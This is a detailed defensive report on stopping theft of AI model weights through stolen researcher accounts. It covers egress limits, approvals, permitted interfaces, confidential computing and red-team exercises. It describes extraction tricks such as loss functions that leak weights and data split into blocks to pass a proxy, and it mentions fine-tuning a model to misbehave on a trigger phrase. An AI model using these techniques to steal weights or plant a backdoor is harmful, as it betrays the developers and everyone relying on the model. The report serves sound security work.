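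The delay is useful only if somebody notices the theft before the copying ends. CircleCI shut off its engineer's access 19 days after the infection. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief could copy 190 gigabytes in that time, more than a quarter of the 4-bit version. At LastPass, eight weeks passed between the export of the engineer's vault and the alert from Amazon, long enough to copy 560 gigabytes, or the entire 4-bit version. A company that detects intruders this slowly needs a limit lower than 10 gigabytes a day. It should also raise an alarm when someone who normally takes out a few megabytes reaches the daily limit several days in a row.

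A thief with ten accounts, each limited to 10 gigabytes a day, could take the 4-bit version in just over five days, so the total across accounts needs a limit too.

The limits can be very low when a person will read the output. In one of RAND's examples, a server returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. RAND estimates that people can read at most about 100 bits per second. The server could send almost nine times that, but a thief would still need 37 years to copy a quarter of the 4-bit version.

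### The dispute over output limits

RAND describes a "heated debate" about limiting the output of systems that can access the weights. Some experts called such limits incredibly useful for prevention and said they hardly affect legitimate work. Others said the limits are ineffective and can't be imposed without severely harming that work.

The supporters have a good argument where ordinary research is concerned. Model weights are unusually large, and most of what a researcher needs to export from an experiment is small. Few other controls still work once a thief has a valid session, an approved request and the ability to run code on the weights.

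The sceptics' argument is stronger for systems that have to send out a lot of data. At SL4, RAND would limit all output from the place where the weights are stored to a fraction of their size, such as 5% a year, and enforce this with hardware such as low-bandwidth cables. For the invented model, 5% is 105 gigabytes. If that system also served a million customers, each could receive about 105 kilobytes a year, or some 17,000 words, which many would use up in a week.

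The same 105 gigabytes is also 20% of the 4-bit version. A limit can therefore be too strict for customers and still let out a worrying share of the model. RAND advises treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are when setting limits, because researchers will probably find further ways to compress them. It also warns that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

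Companies also move whole models, for example to a new data centre. Each transfer needs an exception to the limit, and a thief who can use the exception can bypass the limit. A company can reduce this risk by allowing large transfers only between its own named systems and requiring several people to approve each one.

After the incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI isolated its higher-risk research jobs from the internet, among other changes. It reported in August 2026 that meeting the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that many jobs were still paused. This partly supports the sceptics, but OpenAI was isolating jobs completely and rebuilding systems in a hurry. A limit that a company designs into a new cluster should cause less expense and delay.

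On present evidence, output limits look worthwhile for research environments but much harder to apply to systems that serve the public. A company can easily test how a limit would affect its researchers by recording for a month how much data each one takes out, without blocking anything. If nearly everyone stays below a gigabyte, a limit at that level will bother very few people.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

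Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) requires stronger protections as the company's models become more capable. In October 2024 the company added a non-binding plan for its next level of security, ASL-3. The plan included ending persistent, high-privilege access to the weights and giving researchers tools that don't need direct access. Anthropic put the ASL-3 protections in place in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

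| Date | Company | Who has access, and for how long | Second person | Data leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenAI | Access to stored weights expires unless someone renews it | Several people approve | Only to approved destinations |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Access to weights expires automatically | A second person authorises each request | "Preliminary" limits on the rate |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Fewer standing privileges in the research environment | No change described | Stronger isolation of higher-risk jobs from the internet |
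| August 2026 | Anthropic | Fewer people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data | No change described | Computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default |

The two companies have chosen similar controls, but it is hard to judge how strong they are because none of these statements gives the number of readers, the length of an access grant or the maximum rate of output. In 2025 Anthropic expected that its egress limits would eventually be low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet. Setting the limits had already helped Anthropic by forcing it to work out how data was leaving its systems.

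Anthropic's August 2026 statement suggests that some standing access had survived the earlier changes. People with that access may still have needed approval to open the weights, since access to a system doesn't always include permission to read every file on it. But an account that can administer the system may be able to get around the approval. The statement also covers automated accounts, which matter because limiting human readers to 20 achieves little if 200 programs can read the same files.

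These changes were part of a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026, after Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. Those figures cover the whole effort, so they don't show how much staff time or product delay the access controls alone required.

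### Which insiders ASL-3 had to stop

Anthropic changed which attackers the ASL-3 standard had to stop in the same month that it activated the standard. The earlier policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The standard still covered "basic insiders", criminal hacker groups and corporate spies.

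Critics objected that the change was too vague. The exclusion covered anywhere from fewer than a hundred people to two or three thousand, depending on how they read "sophisticated insider". Anthropic said in its announcement that it would keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

The change doesn't formally affect theft by an outsider with a researcher's login, because criminal hackers were always in scope. But the activity appears under the same account whether the researcher or a thief is using it, so controls that can't stop her from copying the weights may not stop a criminal who controls her laptop either.

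Unlike the researcher, a thief with only a copy of her session can't touch her security key, and may not be able to answer an approver's questions on a call. A company whose security standard doesn't cover threats from trusted employees should therefore check that it has such controls, which a thief would fail even if the employee would pass.

### Approving without looking

People who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. If 300 people with read access each make two requests a day, approvers get 600, nearly all of them genuine, whereas 20 people would make only 40. Shorter grants add to the approvers' work, because replacing an eight-hour grant with two four-hour ones doubles the number of requests.

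Habit may also explain the 93% approval rate among users of Anthropic's coding agent, since most of the actions they saw were presumably harmless.

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. A researcher who uses the same model every day for a month could get one approval for the month, with a tight egress limit and a requirement to touch her key each day. The approver can then spend more time on unusual requests, such as a first request for a model from another project. The system should also stop anyone from sending the same request to one approver after another until somebody accepts it.

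Someone should go back to a few approvals each week and ask the approver what the access was for. If approvers often can't remember, the company has two-party authorisation in name only.

### Emergency access

Most companies have some form of emergency access, often called "break glass" access, that skips the normal checks. Without it, if a training run failed at 3 am and the engineer on call couldn't reach anyone to approve her access, thousands of processors would sit idle until she could.

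RAND's experts described people in operations, legal and law-enforcement roles who have such access even at companies with several layers of defence. Some can get all the relevant encryption keys. RAND is particularly worried about these accounts because they bypass so many protections and because some of their holders know little about technology and are easier to attack. These people belong on the list of readers even if they have never opened a checkpoint.

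RAND warns that an attacker might also create the emergency by disrupting an important service, so that staff switch off defences in their hurry to repair it. A thief with a researcher's account may be able to do this quite easily, by overloading a cluster or deleting files a job depends on.

The best solution is to make emergency access rarely necessary. If two people are on call at all times, preferably in different time zones, one can approve the other's request within minutes. When that fails, emergency access should skip only the approval. The engineer should still have to use her security key, and the egress limit should still apply, since she can usually repair a training run without taking the weights out of the cluster. The system should alert several colleagues as soon as she uses the access, end it after an hour or two, and require someone else to review her actions by the next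 day.

The procedure for replacing a lost security key needs similar care. RAND points out that companies often neglect such alternative ways of logging in. A thief doesn't need the researcher's original key if the help desk will register a new one for anyone who sounds like a researcher in a hurry.

At SL5, RAND would go further and forbid any way of recovering a lost decryption key. Attackers would then have no recovery system to target, but a company that lost its key could lose a model that took months of computing to train. The rule therefore makes more sense for a spare copy of the weights than for the only copy.

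### Exceptions that become permanent

Researchers often need to do things that the rules don't allow. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that exceptions are sometimes vital and that it compensates for them with other controls. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work it still had to do. Neither company has said how many exceptions it has.

Exceptions accumulate because people request them when they need access, and nobody has a reason to remove them later. Suppose the invented company has 20 readers and gives two more people permanent access each month to meet a deadline. It will have 44 readers after a year and 68 after two, although the official limit is still 20. If each exception instead expires after 30 days, only about two will be active at any time.

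Each exception therefore needs an end date that the system enforces, and a named person who has to make the case again if the work takes longer. If researchers keep renewing the same exception, the rule probably doesn't suit their work. The company should then change the rule or build them a safer tool.

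## Letting researchers use weights without copying them

Researchers usually need a model's answers, not its weight files. At SL3, RAND would therefore remove direct read access for everyone, including the people who work on the weights every day. They would instead use a permitted interface, which restricts how they can use the weights and prevents them from copying them. A thief with a researcher's account would face the same restrictions.

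RAND describes three kinds of interface. A company's security team can reject any of them or add its own, but every copy of the weights must be behind at least one.

| Interface | What a researcher can do | What prevents copying |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed functions | Call functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse | No function gives out the weights |
| Output-limited environment | Run any code on the weights | Very little data can leave |
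| Isolated network | Run any code and produce any amount of output | The machines have no outside connections, and security staff keep storage devices out of the room |

A thief can use an ordinary training job to copy a model because the job can run any code, produce any amount of output and connect to a network. Each interface removes one of these abilities.

The isolated network protects especially well against stolen logins, because a thief in another country would have to enter the room to use one. RAND considers it promising for the most flexible research but expensive and hard to expand. Its security depends on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper, and keeping digital devices out of the room may get harder.

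### Text in, tokens out

The simplest reviewed function is inference, or running the model. The researcher sends text through an interface similar to the one the public uses, and the server returns tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. The server can also return a score for each possible next token, showing how likely the model was to choose it.

Every answer depends on the weights, so it reveals a little about them. RAND suggests limiting how fast each login can run the model, and estimates that even at 100 tokens per second, extracting all the weights would probably take months. That estimate looks cautious for the model with 1.05 trillion parameters. A token chosen from about 131,000 possibilities carries 17 bits, so 100 tokens per second carry about 212 bytes per second. At that rate, extracting a quarter of the 4-bit version would take almost 20 years.

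Token probabilities reveal more about a model than the tokens alone. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that someone can use these probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, such as its size. A company can limit them to researchers who need them, and to the few most likely tokens.

### Fine-tuning in two halves

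Training repeats a short cycle. In the forward pass, the model processes an example. A loss function then calculates a number, called the loss, which is higher for worse results. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the model to find the gradients, which show how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly.

RAND proposes splitting this cycle between the server and the researcher:

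1. The researcher sends embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. The server runs the forward pass and returns the results from the final layer.
2. She calculates the loss on her own machine, along with its gradients for those results.
3. She sends the gradients to the server, which runs the backward pass and returns the gradients for her embeddings.

In symbols, the model uses weights W to turn an input x into a result h. The researcher knows x and h, chooses the loss L, and sends ∂L/∂h. The server can then calculate ∂L/∂x, which it returns, and ∂L/∂W, which it needs to update the weights. RAND doesn't describe the update, but presumably the server would do it without sending out ∂L/∂W. That gradient contains one number for every weight, so sending it would mean transferring as many numbers as there are weights in the model.

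### How a loss function can give the weights away

RAND warns that an interface that accepts any loss function and returns the loss can leak the whole model, much like code that reads one weight at a time.

A loss function normally scores the model's answer. If it runs on the server, it may also be able to read the weights, as some legitimate loss functions do to penalise large weights. A thief could write a loss function that ignores the answer and returns the value of a weight as the loss. This would look like ordinary training to the monitoring system, because ordinary training also returns a number each time.

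A 64-bit number can hold sixteen 4-bit weights, so copying the model with 1.05 trillion parameters would take about 66 billion numbers. At 1,000 numbers a second, the copying would take roughly two years. If the interface returns separate losses for 1,000 examples at once, the time falls to 18 hours.

Access to the middle of a model is also risky, because it can let a user read weights directly from the output. Much of a layer's computation is multiplying its input by a table of weights. If a user can multiply that table by an input with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, the output is one column of the table. RAND's fine-tuning functions avoid this by exposing only the two ends of the model, with many layers between them.

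That makes extracting the weights harder, but not impossible. Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that access to gradients and activations, the numbers a model computes while processing an input, can help someone recover parts of a model. RAND would offer the fine-tuning functions only to trusted researchers. A stolen account may belong to one of them, so the company should also limit how often each account can call these functions.

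### Remote fine-tuning services

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, already sells a fine-tuning service that works much like RAND's proposal. *Tinker* explains that users write a short program that runs on their own computer, which needs no special processors. The program calls functions that calculate gradients, update the model, generate text and save the result, while the service runs the cluster. In December 2025, the company opened the service to everyone and added a trillion-parameter model, so the method isn't limited to small models.

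Users can also write any loss function they like, and the service never runs their code. Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* explains that the server sends the user the log-probability of each relevant token. The user's computer calculates the loss and its gradient with respect to each log-probability, and sends the gradients back. The server multiplies each log-probability by its gradient, adds up the products, and trains on the total.

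That total changes the weights exactly as the user's own loss function would. Suppose the loss is the square of a single log-probability, which is currently −2. Its gradient is 2 × −2, or −4. The server trains on −4 times the log-probability, which also has a gradient of −4. The server therefore computes the correct update without having the loss function, and the loss function runs without access to the weights.

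This method takes 1.5 times as much computing as a built-in loss function, because the server has to run an extra forward pass, and it can take up to three times as long. Fireworks AI offers a similar function that divides the work the same way.

Tinker's models have public weights, and users can download the versions they train, so it isn't a permitted interface. A company offering a similar service for secret weights would have to remove the download function. Tinker trains only adapters and leaves the original weights unchanged. Thinking Machines Lab believes this works as well as full fine-tuning for many purposes, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers.

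Amazon's service is closer to what an AI company would need, because the weights of its Nova models are secret. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) says that customers can start from early Nova checkpoints, use scoring functions that run in their own environment, and import the finished model into Bedrock, AWS's service for running models. WorkOS, a software company, reports that customers don't get the raw weights and can't move the models elsewhere. If so, outsiders are already fine-tuning a secret model without receiving a copy.

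AI companies may have similar tools for their own staff. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) claims Tinker offers the same interface frontier labs use internally. Even if that is right, the labs' researchers may also be able to open the checkpoint files.

### What access each kind of research needs

The best evidence about researchers' needs concerns people outside the companies. Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed 12 AI researchers and reviewed 66 safety papers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. Charnock and colleagues sort outside evaluators' access into three levels. AL1 (black-box) lets evaluators question the model and see its answers. AL2 (grey-box) adds probabilities, some activations and fine-tuning. AL3 (white-box) adds all activations and gradients, and custom loss functions.

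Charnock and colleagues don't list copies of the weights under AL3, and point out that an interface can let researchers use white-box methods while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three labels but includes full access to the weights in AL3. A company that promises someone "AL3 access" should say which definition it means.

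Employees may need more access than outsiders, because they build the model as well as study it. Bucknall and Trager's review does include 37 papers from private companies, 26 of which studied only models the company had built. But those papers show how researchers worked with full access, and some of the researchers might have managed with less.

| Work | What it needs | Suitable interface | What researchers lose |
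|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Many answers, often with probabilities | Inference | Very little |
| Fine-tuning | Their own data, losses and scores | Split forward and backward passes | Some speed, and freedom to change the training method |
| Interpretability | Reading and changing activations, and sometimes weights | Reviewed functions for common methods; an output-limited environment or isolated network for others | Large exports and many familiar tools |
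| Architecture research | Freedom to rewrite the model's code | Ordinary jobs on small, unprotected models; an output-limited environment for large ones | Quick trials on the best models |
| Debugging a training run | Immediate measurements from every layer and machine | Prepared reports, then an output-limited environment | Ordinary debugging tools on the live run |

Evaluation should be the first work to move to an interface. Of the 15 evaluation papers in Bucknall and Trager's review, five used models only through an interface, and interviewees said that asking questions and reading answers was enough for much of this work. A researcher can compare last night's checkpoint with earlier ones in the same way. The interface must make new checkpoints available quickly and keep old ones available so that she can repeat a test. Otherwise, she will have good reason to ask for the weight files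 again.

Some evaluations also involve fine-tuning, which can bring out abilities that a model doesn't normally show. The split forward and backward passes can handle that, as well as much of the research on making models behave as intended. Almost three-quarters of the papers on that research used fine-tuning, and none relied on an interface alone. But the papers date from 2023 or earlier, before services such as Tinker existed, so they are weak evidence of what an interface could do now.

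### The hard case of interpretability

Bucknall and Trager found that interpretability research needs the most access. One researcher told them, "you'd need everything", including full access to the code. Interviewees disagreed about whether an interface could ever be enough. One thought researchers could trace what happens inside a model without seeing the exact numbers, but another objected that this would still reveal a great deal about the architecture.

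That objection matters less for a company's own staff, since many of them already know the architecture. The optimist can also fairly argue that some research methods don't require seeing the model's numbers. A researcher can switch off part of a model and see how its behaviour changes without knowing the values she removed. She can also train a probe, a small program that looks for something such as dishonesty in the activations, without seeing the activations.

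Doing this work on the server also solves much of the output-size problem. Suppose a model passes 16,384 numbers from one layer to the next for each token, at 2 bytes per number. Under RAND's example quota of 1 gigabyte a month, a researcher could export one layer's activations for about 30,000 tokens, which is less text than a short novel. Exporting a simple probe trained on millions of tokens might use only 33 kilobytes of that quota.

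New methods are harder to support because they need new code that runs beside the weights and could leak them, just as a loss function could. The company can offer common methods as reviewed functions and run the rest in an environment that limits output. Researchers who need to look at large amounts of raw data can use an isolated network. At SL5, RAND expects all research that needs direct access to the weights, including some interpretability work, to take place on a completely isolated network that lets out at most 50 gigabytes a month.

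Researchers can still write their code at their own desks. Bucknall and Trager mention a proposal by OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, for outside auditors to write programs using mock parts of an AI system and then run them remotely on the real one. An employee could similarly find most of her mistakes on a small model with random weights before using any of her quota.

### Architecture research and debugging

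Architecture research needs the most freedom to change code, but may need the least access to valuable weights. Researchers usually try a new design by training small models from scratch, which a company may not need to protect. A promising design eventually needs a large training run, whose code the company can review. The difficult cases are experiments that convert an existing large model to a new design. A fixed set of functions can't support these experiments because the functions depend on the old design, so researchers need an output-limited environment.

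Debugging is more urgent, because the engineer on call can't wait for a review while a large run is down. She can often find the fault from measurements such as the average size of the gradients in each layer. The company can prepare these measurements in advance, and they take up very little data.

When those reports don't explain the failure, she needs an output-limited environment where she can run her own code and the usual debugging tools. At RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, 10,000 processors each printing one 40-byte error message would immediately use up the hour's allowance, so the environment must group identical messages before sending them out.

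### Keeping weights encrypted while in use

Even a well-designed interface may not stop somebody who can read the server's memory, where the weights are normally unencrypted. Confidential computing is meant to keep such a person from reading them. The hardware protects an area called a trusted execution environment and keeps data encrypted everywhere else. Administrators can't read what is inside the environment, and the hardware can prove which program is running there.

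RAND includes confidential computing at SL4, "when available". In 2024 it described the technology as still nascent for graphics processors, which do most AI computing, and possibly not ready for production use. The versions that existed then didn't protect against physical attacks. RAND included it anyway because the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important. A company choosing equipment now should check current products against RAND's conditions:

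- The hardware resists physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights is created inside the protected area and never leaves it.
- The protected area runs only code that someone has audited and signed in advance, and that code returns only the model's response.

For stolen researcher accounts, the condition on code matters most, because if the protected area runs whatever a researcher submits, a thief's program will run there alongside the decrypted weights. Confidential computing might have stopped CircleCI's intruder from taking keys out of a running program, but it can't replace an output limit where researchers run their own code.

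It can also be inconvenient. Charnock and colleagues note that some systems that give outsiders access through protected environments require everyone involved to be online at the same time. They expect that such tools will have to run large computations more efficiently before companies can use them reliably at scale.

At SL5, RAND proposes keeping the weights in a device modelled on a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine that uses a secret key without releasing it. The device would only run and fine-tune the model, and its hardware would restrict the loss function. RAND knew of no working version in 2024. It left open how thousands of processors would keep their weights synchronised during training, and how a company would copy a model to more devices when demand rose.

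### Protecting the interface itself

The program behind an interface can read the weights, so anyone who can change that program may be able to copy them. At SL4, RAND recommends that each change to the interface wait at least 24 hours, in addition to getting the two approvals that SL3 requires. A thief who has stolen several employees' accounts then can't propose and approve a change while everyone else is asleep. RAND also recommends using as little outside software in the interface as possible.

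The interface has to check which models each researcher may use. If it checks only that she is an employee, her account can run every model the interface can read, which repeats the confused-deputy mistake. The company also has to remove the old permissions once researchers have switched. Otherwise, a thief can bypass the new interface and open the checkpoint in the bucket.

### What a stolen account can still do

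A thief with a researcher's account can run any model the researcher can. Some of those models may be more dangerous than the public version, because researchers often test models without safety training. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who uses such a model to help with a cyberattack, and a thief could do the same. Few researchers need these versions every day, so the company can require separate approval to use them.

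The thief can also use the model's answers to train an imitation, which Bucknall and Trager note can be a cheap way to copy some of a model's abilities. At 100 tokens per second, the thief could collect about 164 million tokens in the 19 days that CircleCI took to shut off its engineer's account. The imitation would probably be weaker than the original, but a limit that protects the weights for 20 years doesn't stop the thief from training one.

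At SL3, RAND recommends looking for such attempts in the pattern of requests, both per user and across all users, so that a thief can't avoid detection by spreading the work over many accounts. Detection is harder inside a research department than on a public service, because a legitimate evaluation may also send a million questions in a night. It would help if researchers registered large evaluations in advance and the lab investigated any that weren't registered.

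A thief using the account can probably also read the researcher's saved answers, test questions and scores, which may show what an unreleased model can do and where its safeguards fail. The company can delete or archive old results, as it would old checkpoints.

The company can end all of this access by closing the account, but it can't take back a copied checkpoint. Any changes the thief has made to a model also remain after the account is closed. A thief with fine-tuning access could weaken a model's safety training, or train it to behave badly only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and save the result where colleagues will use it. The interface should therefore save every fine-tuned model as a new version, without overwriting the original, and record which account made it. After a theft, the company can then withdraw every version the account has made since the earliest plausible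 date of the theft, along with any versions colleagues have built on them.

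## Testing the limits from an ordinary researcher's account

A company can run an assumed-breach exercise to check whether its access graph and limits match what a stolen account can actually do. It authorises a red team, meaning testers who act as attackers, to start from an account that it treats as already stolen and try to reach the weights.

Starting a test from a researcher's account saves time. In one of the exercises below, the testers sent phishing emails to 13 employees. Only one ran the malicious files, and a security control stopped them from working, so the testers had to find another way in. That result is useful for judging a company's email defences, but it doesn't show how far a researcher's account reaches.

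### How far the US government's testers got

No AI company seems to have published a report of a test aimed at its weights. The most detailed public reports on other organisations come from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which tests federal agencies and, at their request, organisations that run critical infrastructure. These tests started outside the network, but most of each report covers what the testers did once inside.

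| Organisation | First foothold | How far the testers got | What they didn't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, 2022 | Employees' workstations, through phishing | Control of the Windows network, and three workstations next to the most sensitive systems | The two sensitive systems that were their targets |
| Federal agency, 2023 | An unpatched web server and, separately, one phished workstation | Control of the Windows network, and systems at partner organisations | No failed target reported |
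| Critical infrastructure, in a report from 2024 | A web server | Control of the Windows network in about two weeks, and several sensitive systems | The network containing industrial equipment |

In all three cases the testers took over a domain controller, the server that checks logins for a Windows network. Whoever controls it can act as almost anyone on that network. CISA chooses which exercises to publish, but it says this level of access is not unusual in its tests.

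At the federal agency, CISA's testers found a password file that a former employee had left on an open network share. The file contained logins for several powerful service accounts, including two whose passwords had not changed in more than eight years. The testers used these accounts to reach a machine that administrators shared, waited for a domain administrator to log in, and stole that administrator's session.

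CISA's 2024 report *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a network that more closely resembles a training cluster. Hundreds of Linux users kept their home folders on one shared file system. The organisation had turned off a default protection to accommodate some old systems, so an administrator on any machine attached to the file system could read every file. The testers gained administrator rights on one web server and collected 61 private SSH keys, two of which belonged to accounts that controlled hundreds of servers. An AI company whose researchers keep keys in their cluster folders should test whether an administrator on one machine can read them all.

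The defenses that worked were fairly ordinary. In 2022 a prompt for a second login factor kept the testers out of one of their two targets. At the federal agency they took over a whole group of servers through the unpatched web server, but couldn't get into the Windows network until they used phishing. Still, CISA thought a patient attacker could probably have gotten in by guessing weak passwords.

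Defenders did much worse. CISA (2023) described the organisation it tested in 2022 as having a mature cyber posture, yet the organisation's staff hardly reacted, even when the testers deliberately tried to get noticed. The federal agency's security team learned of the intrusion only after five months, when CISA told them. Security software had caught several of the testers' tools, but staff didn't always read the alerts. System administrators had also spent weeks looking into odd activity without telling the security team.

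CISA published another report in August 2026, covering two more organisations. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that a water facility quickly detected and blocked the testers, while a government organisation failed to act on its alerts. The water facility's response took minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the testers eventually took over both organisations' Windows networks, presumably because the exercise continued after the water facility contained the first intrusion. The headline's claim that one organisation detected nothing conflicts with the accounts of ignored alerts, though nobody suggests that the government organisation stopped the attack.

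### Choosing the accounts

The organiser should test at least two accounts. One should belong to a researcher picked at random from those with about average reach in the access graph. The other should belong to someone with wide permissions, such as an engineer who maintains the checkpoint storage. The first shows what a thief gets from a lucky phishing email, and the second shows what a thief gets by choosing the victim carefully.

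A real researcher's account is better for this test than a new one with the same roles, if the researcher agrees and the testers stay out of her personal messages. A new account avoids disturbing anybody, but it lacks the old group memberships, three-year message history and forgotten keys in the home folder that the testers need to find. The testers can begin with a copy of the researcher's session and later take control of her laptop, because the two thefts give an attacker different access.

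A few people inside the company, whom CISA calls trusted agents, have to know about the exercise. They choose the targets, hear about dangerous flaws immediately, and work out whether suspicious activity is part of the test. The security team shouldn't know in advance, or it will watch more closely than usual.

### Scope and stop rules

The testers need written permission that lists the systems they may enter. They shouldn't copy real weights, change or delete files, or open customers' data. If they find they can open a real checkpoint, they should record how and go no further. They should also stop if they might interrupt a training run or they see signs of a real intruder.

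CISA found that an unknown outsider had also exploited the flaw its testers used to enter the federal agency. The testers had reported the flaw promptly, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available fix. The rules should therefore set a deadline for repairing dangerous flaws during the exercise, even if the repair closes the testers' route. The trusted agents can then give the testers another starting point.

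The organiser also has to decide what happens if the defenders catch the testers early. In the 2024 report, defenders spent several weeks removing the testers from the network, until the testers held only four machines. The trusted agents and testers then agreed that the defenders would report what they saw without blocking it. This compromise is sensible because the company can record how long containment took and still learn how far the account would have reached.

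The federal exercise crossed into two partner organisations, and a test at an AI company could do the same if the company shares accounts or networks with outside evaluators, suppliers or a cloud provider. The company can't authorise tests of their systems itself, so it needs their agreement or has to exclude those systems.

The trusted agents should talk to each other outside the network under test. At the federal agency, staff discussed their investigations through accounts on the network that the testers controlled. The findings also need protection after the test, because they are effectively directions for stealing the weights.

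### A checkpoint full of random numbers

The target should be a dummy checkpoint, a set of files that looks like a checkpoint but contains random numbers. It should have the same format, encryption and access list as a real one, and the same service accounts should be able to read it. If it is easier to open than the real checkpoints, the exercise won't show how well they are protected. The organiser can hide a short code in the last file and ask the testers to report it, which proves that they read the file and didn't just see its name.

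The company can measure the share of checkpoints an account can reach by putting a dummy beside each important model. Forty full-size dummies of a 2.1-terabyte model would fill 84 terabytes, but only one needs to be full size.

The testers should then try to move the large dummy to an outside server that the company owns. CISA's testers tried something similar with one gigabyte of mock data. In 2022 nobody reacted. In the exercise from the 2024 report, a network device, probably a proxy, blocked the first attempt, but the data got through when the testers sent it in blocks of 100 megabytes. The defenders blocked the destination hours later. An egress limit therefore has to count the total amount of data sent as well as the size of each transfer.

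RAND also recommends fake weights at SL3, but as a trap, called a honeypot. It suggests placing them on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to, with an alarm that goes off when anyone opens them. RAND notes that many experts consider honeypots ineffective. A thief who follows a researcher's normal routes might never visit a server that no researcher uses. The organiser of the exercise can help settle the question for one company by planting a honeypot without telling the testers and seeing whether they open it.

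### What to record

For every step that gets them closer to the weights, the testers should record the time, the identity they used, and the permission or credential that allowed it. The organiser adds whether the step caused an alert and whether the access graph contained the corresponding edge. A finding such as "Anyone in the evaluation group can submit jobs under the backup service's account" is more useful than "The testers reached model B" because it identifies what to fix.

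These results are invented, for a typical researcher's account at a company with 40 important checkpoints:

| Measure | First exercise | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the first readable checkpoint | 4 | 9 |
| Working hours to the first readable checkpoint | 11 | 52 |
| Share of checkpoints reached | 12 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Other identities gained | 7 | 3 |
| Steps on that path that the graph had predicted | 3 of 4 | 9 of 9 |
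| Working hours until defenders contained the testers | Not contained | 30 |

The hours depend on the testers' skill, so they are more useful for comparing exercises by similar teams than for estimating how long a thief would need. In the second exercise, the defenders would have stopped an equally fast thief 22 hours before they reached the first checkpoint. They let the testers continue only to measure the rest of the path.

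The step missing from the graph in the first exercise may matter more than the 11 hours. If the graph omitted a key in one shared notebook, it probably omits keys in others that other accounts can open. If the testers reach nothing, the report should state how long they tried, such as "no checkpoint in 60 hours", and avoid the word "secure".

Testers should repeat the exercise from the same account after the fixes. CISA's 2024 report gives a small example of why. Its testers created powerful new accounts, and nobody noticed because the relevant alert was switched off. After the organisation switched it on, the testers created such accounts again and the alert worked.

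The original testers can quickly recheck their old route, but a new team should look for other routes. The federal agency's defenders were used to catching internal testers who used familiar methods, and CISA's different methods got past nearly all of their detection.

### What RAND asks of testers

At SL2, RAND asks only for mandatory external reviews. SL3 adds continuous testing by the company's own security team and an outside red team with these advantages:

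- elite members, often with experience at organisations that specialise in finding software flaws
- enough money for complicated attacks
- access to the system's design and code
- employee credentials, so that they can test what an insider could do
- any further access they request, if it lets them test another part of the system

They have to pay particular attention to the interface to the weights and the system that authenticates its users.

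It is fair to give testers the network design, because a real attacker can spend months learning it. CISA's testers in the 2024 report started with no knowledge of the organisation's systems and never found a way into the industrial network. It is unclear whether no path existed or they ran out of time. Testers with the network plans could have given a more useful answer. But knowing the design makes the hours they take less realistic, so a company might first let them work from the account alone and then show them the design.

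RAND also wants two independent security layers at SL3, each strong enough to hold if the other fails completely. Testers should attack each layer separately, and the failure of either counts as a failure of the whole system. In a test from a researcher's account, the organiser could approve the testers' request for the dummy, as if they had fooled the second approver, and see whether the egress limit holds. At SL4, testers start on the server that stores the weights and look for ways to get information out.

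### A good result from one account

In 2022, CISA's testers failed to reach one of their targets only because the exercise ended before they could try what CISA called a "seemingly viable plan". Someone reading only the list of systems they reached might have concluded that this one was well protected.

A test of one account is also weak evidence about the others. Suppose 20 of a company's 400 researchers have a forgotten path to the best model. An exercise that starts from one randomly chosen account has a 95% chance of missing all 20, and ten such exercises still have about a 60% chance of missing them all. A company therefore needs both the access graph, which covers every account but may lack edges, and the exercises, which find missing edges but cover few accounts.

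The stop rules bar testers from some things thieves do. The LastPass intruder broke into an engineer's home computer, and few companies would let testers do that to an employee. A company can partly make up for this by giving the testers a second account, as though they had stolen it from an employee's home computer. Permissions also change within days, so a clean result in March is weak evidence that the limits still hold in June.

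### Less time to respond

AI models can now do some of this work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported that a newer version did so in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

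With only ten attempts each, chance could explain much of the difference between three and six successes. But a thief needs only one success. If attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures, a thief who makes five attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once at a 30% success rate, and a 99% chance at a 60% rate.

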